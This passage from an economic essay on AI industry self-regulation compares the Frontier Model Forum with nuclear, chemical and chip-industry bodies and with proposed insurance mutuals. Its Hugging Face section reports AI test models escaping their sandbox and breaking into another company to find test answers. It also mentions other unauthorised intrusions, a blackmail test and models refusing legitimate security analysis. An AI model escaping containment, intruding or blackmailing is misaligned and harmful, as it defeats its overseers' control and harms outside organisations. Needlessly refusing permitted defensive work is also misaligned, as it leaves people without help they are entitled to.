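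If only companies that report can read the others' reports, each has a reason to contribute, because it pays $50,000 for its own report and gets $100,000 worth of value from the others. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn reached a similar conclusion about computer security in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). In their model, sharing can make all the firms better off, but without suitable incentives each firm tries to use the others' information and withholds its own. The Forum has not announced a rule of this kind. It may not need one, since it has only six members and everybody would notice a company that never reported.

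Members have a stronger commercial reason to report unauthorised distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a more capable one, which is much cheaper than building the capability from scratch. Developers often do this with their own models, but rivals may do it without permission. In April 2026 Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect such copying. It cited an estimate by American officials that unauthorised distillation costs US laboratories billions of dollars a year in profit. If the exchange prevented 1 per cent of a $1 billion loss, it would save the companies $10 million, more than three times the Forum's revenue for 2025.

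Members also have a safety reason to share information about copying. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* warns that someone who copies a model's abilities does not necessarily copy its safeguards. Since commercial and safety motives both favor sharing, the sharing reveals little about which motive is stronger. Comparing how readily members report copying and jailbreaks would reveal more, because a company that reports a jailbreak has to admit that its own safeguards failed, while one that reports copying is the victim. If members eagerly reported copying but rarely reported jailbreaks, commercial interest would be the better explanation.

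Even information sharing about copying remains limited, because the companies are unsure what antitrust law permits. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on antitrust law and export controls. He also advised it to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones. He may well be right, since companies take time to trust a new body with their secrets, but the advice also favors the existing channel he heads. The Forum does not lobby, and he presented his testimony as information for public debate.

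### Three roles for revenue

A safety body depends on what its members can afford, what their customers will pay for and where its own income comes from. All three concern revenue, but they affect contributions differently.

The Forum's largest members could afford far more than they give. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported spending about $49 billion on research and development in 2024. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of the Forum's 2024 revenue of $2 million in about 21 minutes, and of the $12 million AI Safety Fund in a little over two hours. Much of Alphabet's research has nothing to do with frontier AI, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters.

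A rich free-rider saves as much by withholding a dollar as a poor one does, so wealth alone gives a company no reason to contribute. Income matters when a company is short of cash, or when its managers have enough to spare that they can spend some on things they care about. Relying on an AI company's voluntary funding for research can also create a conflict of interest, because the research may lose that funding if sales fall, and its findings might reduce sales.

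Sales affect contributions more directly when buyers want evidence that a product is safe. Suppose a hospital contract would bring a developer $20 million in profit. Spending $1 million on a shared test is worthwhile if it raises the developer's chance of winning the contract by more than five percentage points. But the developer then benefits from a test that it passes and its rivals fail, and it may resist a harder version that would expose its weaknesses.

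Relying on members for income creates a different conflict. The Forum is funded by its members' fees, and its board consists of their representatives. If all six members paid equally, losing one would cut its income by a sixth. Such a body would find it awkward to publish a ranking with one of its members at the bottom, whatever its staff thought of the evidence. A body with many small members would risk less income by upsetting one of them, but might struggle to raise enough money.

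Certification carries a greater risk, because an organisation that charges for certificates loses income whenever it refuses one. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, tested a way around this with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other inspectors check a sample of their readings. These auditors passed far fewer factories that were over the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment does not show how much the source of payment mattered on its own.

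### What the Forum's budget leaves out

The Frontier Model Forum has reported how it divided its spending in two fiscal years. It spent 55 per cent on programmes and 42 per cent on administration in one year, and 61 and 35 per cent in the other. The rest went on fundraising and similar work. If its spending in fiscal 2025 roughly matched its $3 million of revenue, it spent no more than about $1.8 million on programmes. It had released no figures for fiscal 2026 by September 2026.

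Staff time and other in-kind work would add to these sums, perhaps a great deal. If each of the six companies lent the equivalent of five full-time experts at $500,000 a year each, they would contribute another $15 million, five times the Forum's revenue. These figures are only illustrative because members do not publish the hours they contribute. The experts may do much of the same work for their own employers anyway, which would make sharing it less of a sacrifice.

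The AI Safety Fund has a separate budget. Its philanthropic donors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. The published accounts do not show how much of the $12 million came from these donors and how much from the four founding companies, so the companies could have given much less than that. The two rounds of grants total about $9.2 million, with an average of roughly $330,000 per recipient in the first and $470,000 in the second. The Forum puts the total allocated at more than $10 million, which may include smaller awards.

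Besides the virology test, the fund paid the research company Nemesys Insights to develop a benchmark for bacterial threats. Its prompts, about 1,000 in total, are arranged around the steps an attacker would have to complete, so developers can see where a model would help most. The Forum planned to release the data after a review of whether publication would be dangerous.

Amazon and Meta are members of the Forum but are not among the fund's named supporters. All six companies signed up for the exchange, which is reserved for members, but only four helped pay for research that outsiders can also use, as the theory of selective incentives predicts. However, the fund began seven months before Amazon and Meta joined, so they may have missed the fundraising round. A second round would be a better test, but the Forum had not announced one by September 2026. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety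 Fund* page mentions only plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles to safety research.

The fund has also moved closer to the companies. The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum, whose board represents AI developers, then took over and now manages grants for research that might embarrass those developers. The first round had supported work on deceptive behaviour in models, and the second covered AI agents and cybersecurity, so the transfer did not obviously steer the money towards subjects harmless to the companies. Comparing the proposals that the Forum rejected with those it accepted would give better evidence of whether the transfer affected which research gets funded.

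### Lessons from chips and open-source software

Other industries have used much larger inducements. In 1987, fourteen American chip makers founded SEMATECH, a research consortium, because they were losing ground to Japanese competitors. The US government contributed about $100 million a year through the Defense Department, and the member companies together matched that amount. Each member paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $50 million therefore paid 2 per cent, while one with sales of $3 billion paid half a per cent.

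The government's match doubled the work members got for their money, but a match is not always enough. In the example where a dollar returns 30 cents to the company that spends it, a one-for-one match raises the return to 60 cents, so the company would still need another 40 cents' worth of private benefit to break even. SEMATECH's members got research results and a say in what the consortium worked on. But they were reluctant to share their own manufacturing methods, so the consortium increasingly turned to improving the equipment they all bought, which was better suited to joint work because no chip maker expected to compete by selling equipment.

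Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow's *High-tech R&D Subsidies* (1996) compared SEMATECH's members with other chip companies and estimated that the consortium led its members to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year. The 14 members may have stopped duplicating each other's experiments, which was part of SEMATECH's purpose. But if sharing saved them that much, they might have formed the consortium without government money. SEMATECH continued after federal funding ended in 1996, although by then taxpayers had helped to build it.

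The Heartbleed flaw shows how companies supported shared software without a government match. In April 2014 researchers revealed that a mistake in OpenSSL, free software that encrypts internet traffic, let attackers read fragments of a server's memory, possibly including passwords. It affected around half a million websites. Some of the richest companies in the world relied on OpenSSL, but Steve Marquess, who handled the project's finances, said it typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. The project also earned money from contracts, and companies had contributed some work. A Google engineer was one of the people who found the flaw.

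Within three weeks, 13 companies had each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years to a new fund, the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Five more joined by the end of May, bringing total pledges to $5.4 million. The initiative soon agreed to pay for two full-time OpenSSL developers. Donors got a say in which projects received money and some good publicity after an embarrassing failure. But their competitors could also use the repaired software for free.

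| Body | Companies at the start | Annual payment by each | Outside money | Mainly for those that paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH | 14 | $1 million to $15 million | About $100 million a year from the US government | Research results and a say in the programme |
| Core Infrastructure Initiative | 13 | At least $100,000 | None | A say in which projects to fund |
| Frontier Model Forum | 4 | About $500,000 in 2025, if all six members paid equally | None | Threat exchange and board seats |

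SEMATECH's members paid about 70 times as much on average as the donors to the Core Infrastructure Initiative. The difference doesn't measure willingness to cooperate, because chip research needs expensive factories, while OpenSSL mostly needed a few more programmers. The Initiative is in some ways the more discouraging case, because a contribution that was trivial for each company would have helped years earlier, but the companies gave only after the public failure of Heartbleed. AI developers might also wait to contribute until after a failure, and theirs could be one that no software update can repair.

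### Paying for a vote

Many industry bodies charge members by tier. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software and hosts the Agentic AI Foundation, has for years charged companies $500,000 for its top tier, $100,000 for the middle tier and $5,000 to $20,000 for the lowest, depending on company size. Top-tier companies can appoint their own directors, while lower-tier companies together elect a few.

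Tiered fees can raise more money than a single fee. Suppose membership is worth $600,000 to each of two large companies and $15,000 to each of 40 small ones. A single fee of $600,000 raises $1.2 million but excludes the small companies, while a single fee of $15,000 includes everybody but raises only $630,000. If the large companies pay $500,000 each and the small ones $10,000 each, all 42 join and the coalition collects $1.4 million. But the higher tier must offer the large companies something extra, or they would choose the cheaper one.

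The Coalition for Secure AI started in July 2024 with two tiers of sponsors. Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and PayPal were premier sponsors, and eight others, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI, were ordinary sponsors. OASIS, the standards organisation that hosts the coalition, lets anyone contribute to the technical work of its open projects without paying, but a governing board drawn from the sponsors oversees each project and approves finished specifications.

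The coalition publishes its guidance and tools, so it offers sponsors prominence and influence rather than exclusive access. Companies outside the coalition can still use the results, which is a considerable advantage over a members-only exchange. But small developers and the public may have to live with decisions made by the sponsors. An unpaid contributor can point out that a security rule would be too expensive for a start-up, but the sponsors decide whether to change it. A vote on a standard may be worth more to a company than the sponsorship fee if the standard gives it an advantage over its rivals.

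### Who is left outside

A club can attract members by reserving benefits for them, but this leaves non-members unprotected. Suppose one jailbreak works on the models of ten developers, and six of them belong to an exchange that warns only its members. Those six repair their models within a week, but an attacker who needs only one working model can use one from the other four. The members' customers are safer, but the public may be hardly any safer unless the outsiders' models are too weak to do much harm.

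Telling everyone at once could also leave outsiders worse off. Suppose each report would prevent $2 million of damage among outsiders if they received it immediately, and $1.5 million if they received it a month later. Immediate release is better if the exchange would continue either way. But if companies pay and report only because they get a month's head start, immediate release would close the exchange for lack of members, and outsiders would lose even the $1.5 million benefit. The better choice therefore depends on how much exclusion members need before they will take part.

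In *Market for Software Vulnerabilities? Think Again* (2005), Karthik Kannan and Rahul Telang compared a public-spirited centre that warns all software users of flaws with a business that buys information about flaws and sells it to subscribers. In their model, the unregulated business almost always does worse for society. It gains from leaking flaws, because attacks on non-subscribers make a subscription more valuable. If it cannot leak them, it may do better than the public centre in some conditions, because payment brings in more reports.

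Nothing suggests that the Forum leaks jailbreaks to frighten outsiders, and as a non-profit with six wealthy members it has little reason to. But members of any club have a weaker version of this incentive. If membership protects a company from attacks that hurt its competitors, members have less reason to share the protection, especially with a competitor that has refused to pay.

The Forum does make much of its work public. By September 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. In November it released a method for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens the method to the scoring system security teams use for software flaws. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, assessors score how much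 capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how easy it is to use and to discover. They combine the scores into a rating so that developers can fix the most dangerous jailbreaks first.

Any developer can use the method, and the Forum invited comments from outsiders until 21 December. Members also benefit if others adopt it, because reports from different companies become easier to compare. But the method only lets non-members rate jailbreaks they already know about. They don't get access to the members' collections of jailbreaks, which the Forum could hardly publish without helping attackers.

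Governments may be outside as well. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a workshop in May, distinguished the voluntary exchange of safety information from formal reports to an authority after an incident. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, and it advised against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report. Lawyers would probably advise companies against warning rivals if every warning could start an official investigation. But if sharing doesn't trigger reporting, six companies could know about a serious weakness that no regulator has heard of.

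The Forum has recognised part of the problem. In its February update, it announced a plan to test voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies, and to set up further secure channels with governments where needed. By September, the Forum had announced no results. A pilot that gave xAI or Mistral useful warnings would make the public safer, but those companies would get for free what the six members pay for. The Forum could ask them to share their own reports instead of paying dues, which would preserve an incentive to contribute without requiring them to join.

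## Reputation and shared blame

A company outside an exchange can damage the reputations of the companies inside it. If a start-up releases a model that helps someone poison a town's water supply, customers and legislators may turn against every AI developer, including the careful ones. Developers therefore have some reason to care how their rivals behave. Whether this leads them to do more or less safety work depends on how outsiders divide the blame.

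### Who pays for one company's mistake

A company has its own reputation when outsiders can distinguish its conduct from that of its rivals. Such a reputation rewards visible leadership, because a company that pays for a test gets the credit for it. Collective reputation is the standing of an industry, which outsiders apply to each company in it. Every company benefits from a good collective reputation, including those that did nothing to earn it.

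In Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), outsiders see only part of what each member of a group has done, so they judge the member partly by the group's record. Members of a group with a bad reputation gain little from behaving well, because few outsiders will believe that they do. They then behave worse, which keeps the group's reputation bad. In the model, one bout of misconduct can harm a group permanently, and newcomers suffer for what earlier members did.

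Suppose one of six AI companies can spend $10 million on a precaution that removes a 5 per cent chance of an accident costing the industry $600 million in lost business. If customers would blame only the company responsible, the precaution saves that company $30 million on average, so it takes the precaution. If customers would blame all six equally, the company's share of the loss is $100 million and the precaution saves it only $5 million on average, so it does not. With these figures, a company will take the precaution unprompted only if it expects to bear more than a third of the loss.

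The other $25 million in savings would go to its five rivals, so they have good reason to press the company to be careful. Shared blame therefore gives each company less reason to behave well and more reason to police the others. An industry that can't organise this policing may end up less safe than one whose customers know which company to blame.

Rivals might also profit from an accident. If customers switch from the company at fault to its competitors, a careful company would rather advertise how different it is than help restore the industry's reputation. We should therefore expect joint policing mainly where outsiders can't tell companies apart, or don't try to.

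### How nuclear operators came to inspect each other

The best-known example began on 28 March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a fairly minor cooling fault. Investigators found that the instruments and alarms were badly designed and that the operators had not been properly trained for emergencies. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* reports that American public support for nuclear energy fell from a record 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979. Some of that fall may have come before the accident, but the loss of support also affected nuclear companies that had no part in running Three Mile Island.

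By December the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees told its history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title describes the operators' position. The institute started with little authority over the companies that funded it and took most of a decade to gain more.

Its main tool was inspection. Every year or two, a team of the institute's staff and experienced people on loan from other operators spent about two weeks at a plant. They watched the control room, looked at maintenance and training, and told the managers what they found. The company had to say what it would do about each problem. The people on loan also took ideas back to their own plants.

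In the institute's early years, a chief executive could ignore its reports. That became harder once the institute began grading plants and showing chief executives each other's grades at a closed annual meeting. Rees thought that embarrassment in front of their peers moved these executives more than a letter from an inspector would have. The public never saw the grades, which made managers more willing to admit problems but also meant that people living near a badly graded plant didn't know its grade.

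Insurance added a financial penalty. Operators can buy cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that an operator must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and that INPO's inspections now help set premiums. A badly run plant therefore costs its owner more to insure, and the other policyholders have an interest in seeing it improve.

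The institute's peer pressure was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to revoke an operator's licence. In 1987 the commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room staff had slept on duty. The institute had already criticised the plant's management without much success. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, citing Rees, reports that the institute then forced out the owner's two top executives by leaking damaging information to the commission, which had the power to keep the plant closed.

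The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one by the early 1990s. The institute was not the only cause, because the commission also tightened its rules after the accident and operators gained experience. But historians and economists generally count the institute among the most successful cases of industry self-regulation.

Fear for their shared reputation led nuclear operators to inspect each other's plants in private, but it also gave them a reason to hide problems from the public. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to expose the failings of both companies. They settled abruptly under pressure from other plant owners, who wanted no more bad publicity.

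### Responsible Care

The chemical industry faced a similar crisis in December 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American producers responded with Responsible Care, a code of conduct that their trade association made a condition of membership. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, dates the American programme to 1989 and attributes it to the public's poor opinion of the industry. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, lists the programme's aims as reducing accidents and pollution, making the industry more credible, and giving local communities a say in the industry's decisions.

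Trade associations rarely impose such codes, since a company can get much of the benefit of an association's lobbying without joining. Jennifer Nash found that environmental codes had appeared only in industries that citizens and officials thought dangerous, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. This fits the theory of collective reputation, because a company in a trusted industry has less to fear from the behavior of other companies in it.

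Members promised to follow detailed management practices but at first reported on their own progress. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the promises made a difference. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on the toxic emissions that American plants have to report to the government. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type, then checked whether members or non-members improved faster.

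Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that members cut pollution significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole, in a sample that Lenox said covered 1,500 chemical companies. Companies choose whether to join, however, so members might have done even worse without the programme. Later estimates tried to correct for this, and in several of them members' plants raised their air pollution, weighted by toxicity and adjusted for output, by 7 to 9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting this pollution by about 6 per cent a year.

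Lenox warns of three problems in programmes of this kind, each of which could explain the result. Members may free-ride on the others' efforts, or relax once the programme's reputation protects them. There may also be adverse selection, because a badly policed programme tends to attract the companies that most need its reputation.

Suppose an industry's badge is worth $5 million to a clean company and $20 million to a dirty one, which has more to hide. If a company can get the badge by filling in forms at a cost of $2 million, both will want it, and the dirty one will want it more. When outsiders eventually learn that the badge means little, its value falls and the clean company leaves first.

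If inspectors could expel members, companies would have to meet the code to stay in. If that cost the clean company $3 million and the dirty one $30 million, only the clean company would join. In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), Lenox and Nash compared four trade associations and found a similar pattern. Responsible Care attracted the more polluting companies in its industry, while a forestry programme that could expel members attracted cleaner ones.

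A badge with strict requirements protects the reputation of each company that earns it, but it does little for the industry's reputation if a company that falls short keeps operating without one. INPO avoided this problem by getting every American nuclear operator to join and making poor performance expensive. An AI body with three members could hold them all to high standards and still not prevent an accident at a fourth company.

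Responsible Care did better at calming investors than at cutting pollution. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other chemical companies' share prices after Bhopal, and that this harm shrank once Responsible Care existed. Investors may have been right to worry less, because the programme might have prevented accidents even though it failed to reduce routine pollution. One analysis of 1988 to 2001 estimated that membership cut a plant's accidents by roughly two-thirds. Membership may also have reassured investors regardless of its effect on safety. An AI industry body could likewise improve the industry's reputation faster than its safety, and no one could tell from share prices whether it had.

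The association later tightened the programme. Nick Basta describes a requirement for outside auditors to check members' management systems, which he expected to make companies more accountable. A system audit mostly checks that a company has sensible procedures and follows them, so a plant can pass while polluting heavily. Such audits can still help. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash reported in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) that American plants certified under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, obeyed air-pollution law better than similar plants without the certificate. The Gujarat experiment suggests that how well audits work depends a good deal on who chooses and pays the auditor.

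### What the nuclear industry had in its favor

The nuclear operators had better inspectors and stronger penalties than the chemical producers, but they also had an easier job.

| | US nuclear power after 1979 | US chemicals in the 1990s | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Every operator | Members of the trade association | No body includes every leading developer |
| Inspection | The institute's staff and engineers from other operators | Mostly self-reported | Outside evaluators, on terms each company negotiates |
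| Penalties | Grades seen by other chief executives, higher premiums, closure by the regulator | No explicit sanctions | No joint sanctions |
| Competition | Little, since most operators had their own territory | Considerable | Intense |

Competition may matter most for AI. A power company in Ohio lost no customers when an engineer from Georgia saw its maintenance records, and state regulators often let it recover repair costs through its prices. But a Google engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn things that are very valuable to Google. In the Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), David Victor, a policy professor on INPO's advisory board, expects AI companies to refuse to lend their best people for this reason. He would have a review body hire its own well-paid engineers.

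On the other hand, AI has fewer leading companies than American nuclear power had operators, and Victor thinks a few large ones working in the United States could make a start. They would be easier to organise than 1,500 chemical companies, but they would still have to deal with what other developers did, in China and elsewhere.

### Policing themselves before the government does

Companies may worry about a damaged reputation chiefly because it leads to new laws. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether a law is worth the expense of campaigning for it. Companies can prevent the campaign by cleaning up just enough that the remaining benefit of a law no longer justifies that expense.

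Suppose a safety law would be worth $10 million to the public and a campaign for it would cost $4 million. If the campaign is certain to succeed, the industry has to provide $6 million worth of voluntary safety to deter it. If the campaign has only an even chance, $2 million worth is enough. If the chance is 40 per cent or less, nobody campaigns even without voluntary safety, so companies provide none, although a campaign could still succeed. In general, if the chance of success is *p*, companies provide 10 − 4/*p* million dollars' worth, or nothing if that is negative.

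Maxwell and his colleagues found some support for this in American data on toxic emissions from 1988 to 1992. Emissions fell faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups, presumably because companies there had the most to fear from new laws. Each company would still rather leave the voluntary effort to its rivals.

More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a 2026 statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to back international work on tools that could slow AI development if necessary. In personal comments reported in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, John Schulman of Thinking Machines said he would prefer the laboratories to design such tools voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but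 he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

The threat of federal regulation then appeared to fade. When six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September, President Trump said he believed they could monitor themselves without further regulation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Victor had argued a week earlier that Washington could no longer credibly threaten to intervene, whoever was president. If companies were acting mainly to prevent federal law, we would expect them to do less from October on.

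The companies did not obviously do less. METR's staff started work inside Anthropic in October, and OpenAI signed up its evaluators in November. Some of that work was already under way, and Washington was not the only source of pressure. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* reports that the Federal Trade Commission disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies on 30 September, and California sued OpenAI in November. The companies had also been asking for federal rules, which a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to do. They may have wanted rules they could accept, a motive the next section examines.

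### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and data for much of the industry. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, and had made them less likely to refuse harmful requests. The models were supposed to stay in a closed environment, but they used a previously unknown flaw to reach a machine with internet access, then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. This is OpenAI's account, which The Decoder summarises.

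Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, several days before OpenAI traced it to its own models. Hugging Face had tried to use leading American models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). People could therefore blame OpenAI for the attack and American developers generally for giving Hugging Face little help.

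Nvidia quickly made the second criticism. On 27 July it announced the Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share security tools for open models. The alliance includes 36 other companies, among them Microsoft and SpaceX, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. Mint's *Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir launch AI safety pact after rogue OpenAI cyberattack* reports that Nvidia said the incident showed that defenders needed open systems they could inspect and run themselves. The alliance may produce useful shared goods, but it also advances the business interests of Nvidia, which sells chips to anyone who runs a model. Its members were distancing themselves from the developers of closed models rather than protecting a reputation they shared with them.

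On 30 July Anthropic announced that it had reviewed its past cybersecurity tests in response to OpenAI's disclosure. It had found three cases in which a Claude model got onto the internet and gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. It encouraged other laboratories to do similar reviews, and Meta and Google later made their own disclosures.

Anthropic risked its reputation by publishing, because a company that admits a failure nobody else had noticed may look worse than a rival that never checked. Keeping quiet was also risky, since the organisations it had entered might have found out for themselves. Once several developers had reported similar incidents, each developer looked less unusual, but the industry looked worse. This would suit a company that wanted the public to see a general problem, whether to get stronger safeguards everywhere or only to reduce attention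 to its own mistakes.

Outsiders did spread the blame to some extent. MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident* describes a letter in which a coalition of safety and policy groups called the OpenAI break-in a clear warning shot and asked for an independent investigation. The groups also cited Anthropic's Mythos model and a 2025 test in which another Anthropic model reportedly resorted to blackmail to argue for rules covering advanced AI in general. The trade commission's investigation likewise covers several companies.

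OpenAI still bore more of the blame than anyone else. The letter asked for an investigation of its break-in, and California sued only OpenAI. Its agents had also spent months probing government databases, including Australia's national healthcare system, which gave people more reason to blame it. Anthropic's high valuation when it sold shares in November suggests that investors did not hold the summer's events against every developer, or thought the damage was small compared with future profits.

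The evidence therefore points to shared suspicion and mostly individual blame. This fits poorly with the view, argued by strategy professor Akhil Bhardwaj in Live Science, that AI companies are hostages of one another. Victor thinks none of the incidents so far is likely to be serious enough to produce a strong system of self-regulation. Nobody has reported deaths from the break-in, and few customers would stop using Claude because of something OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. A disaster on the scale of Bhopal might make the companies' fortunes depend much more on one another.

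### Whether the timing fits

If fear for a shared reputation drives joint work, that work should increase soon after a shock. Some of the dates fit this prediction. etnet's *Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026) reports that the three companies had held several working-group meetings since July about a joint standards body, the latest in the second week of September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says they hope to open it by early 2027. If they do, it will have taken about as long to form as the nuclear institute, which took a little under nine months. The chemical producers took more than four years after Bhopal.

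But the meetings could have started before the Hugging Face break-in. The companies already had reasons to cooperate and were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum. Hassabis proposed his testing body in July, though he might have drawn up the plan earlier.

Other things changed at the same time, including the pace of AI progress and Anthropic's preparations to sell shares. A company concerned only about its own reputation could also have promised to admit evaluators. The clearest responses to the incident came from individual companies, such as Anthropic's review of its tests. The standards body, which had not opened by December, would be better evidence of concern for a shared reputation, particularly if its members agreed to let it inspect them and publish embarrassing findings.

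Minutes of the July meetings might show whether executives talked about customers' loss of trust in AI generally or about how to avoid becoming the next OpenAI. If one company had a second serious accident, its rivals' response could also be informative. Rivals that tightened their own controls and offered it help probably thought its failure would hurt them, while those that advertised their own safety records probably saw an opportunity.

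### Nuclear insurance for AI

Some researchers want AI companies to copy the nuclear industry's insurance as well as its inspections. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes a law requiring the few leading developers to insure against specified catastrophes, such as an attack with biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Each would need perhaps $2 billion of cover or more. A company could not satisfy the law by setting up its own insurer. Ideally, the developers would jointly own a mutual insurer. If they failed to form one, the government would make the insurance industry provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

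*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also recommends an industry mutual. It would draw on the expertise of traditional insurers and sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. The report predicts that a mutual would encourage companies to police each other. An AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would hurt all of them even without a mutual, but a mutual would make that shared harm a visible financial cost.

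How well this works depends on how the mutual sets its premiums. In the earlier example, one company's carelessness cost an average of $30 million. Suppose that carelessness raises the mutual's expected claims by the same amount. If the six members pay equal premiums, each pays $5 million more, and the careless company still has no reason to spend $10 million on the precaution. This is the same problem that shared blame creates. If the mutual instead charges the careless company the full $30 million, the company saves $20 million by taking the precaution.

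*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* notes that the American government based nuclear operators' indemnity fees on each plant's maximum power output, so operators couldn't lower their fees by running a plant more carefully. An AI mutual that charged by computing power or revenue would have the same weakness. To charge careful developers less, it would need inspectors who could tell them from careless ones, and developers would have to let the inspectors in.

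Critics doubt that anyone can price the risk, since there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. Cristian Trout, who wrote the insurance proposals that draw most heavily on nuclear power, accepts that pricing will be crude. He replies that regulators would face the same lack of evidence, and that an insurer can refuse to cover a company until it adopts particular safeguards. Trout works for an AI insurer, so he has a financial interest in the idea, but his second reply seems sound. Cyber insurers already require customers to use secure logins without knowing exactly how likely each customer is to be attacked.

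The market is also currently far too small. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that one specialist policy from Munich Re, a large reinsurer, covers up to $50 million, a fortieth of what Trout's law might require. The head of another AI insurer said that the billions of dollars of cover the largest developers want does not exist "on planet Earth". Anthropic warned prospective investors in its registration statement that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. A mutual would partly address this problem, since its members would supply much of the money themselves.

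A mutual of AI developers would have trouble spreading risk, though. Insurance works best when policyholders have accidents at different times. AI Central's *The coverage gap* quotes a broker at Aon who thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but worries about a fault in a widely used model causing thousands of claims at once. A mutual with six members would be especially exposed if their models shared a weakness. Members might also dispute what counts as an AI incident, which *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises as a difficulty in applying nuclear arrangements to AI.

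Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* makes the most basic objection to insurance, that it is no use against existential harm because nobody could compensate the victims afterwards. The article calls for licences and independent tests before a model's release. Trout agrees that neither insurers nor governments could pay for an existential disaster. Insurance against smaller catastrophes might still lead companies to take precautions that also reduce the largest risks, but this is too uncertain to rely on.

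Premiums might not change companies' behaviour much. Trout says insurers might charge 6 to 10 per cent of the sum insured for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At that rate, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. He doubts that Altman or Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. If he is right, an insurer's power to withhold cover, and so stop a company from operating legally, would matter more than the price. The insurer would then in effect be a regulator owned by the companies it regulates. Trout admits that private regulation of this kind might discourage governments from building their own expertise.

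He does not expect developers to form such a mutual unless the law requires it, and the history of the nuclear industry supports his view. In 1975, Congress made each operator liable for part of the cost of a serious accident at any other operator's plant, but the payments would be due only after an accident. The operators did not set up an effective system for policing each other until after the Three Mile Island accident.

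## Control over the rules as a private benefit

Companies that write the safety rules for an industry can choose rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves. A company that valued this power enough might fund a standards body and lend it experts even if it didn't care whether the standards made anyone safer. Critics accused leading AI developers of this in autumn 2026, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

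The critics' argument runs as follows:

1. Complying with a safety standard involves large fixed costs, which stay the same however much a company sells.
2. The companies that found a standards body write its standards.
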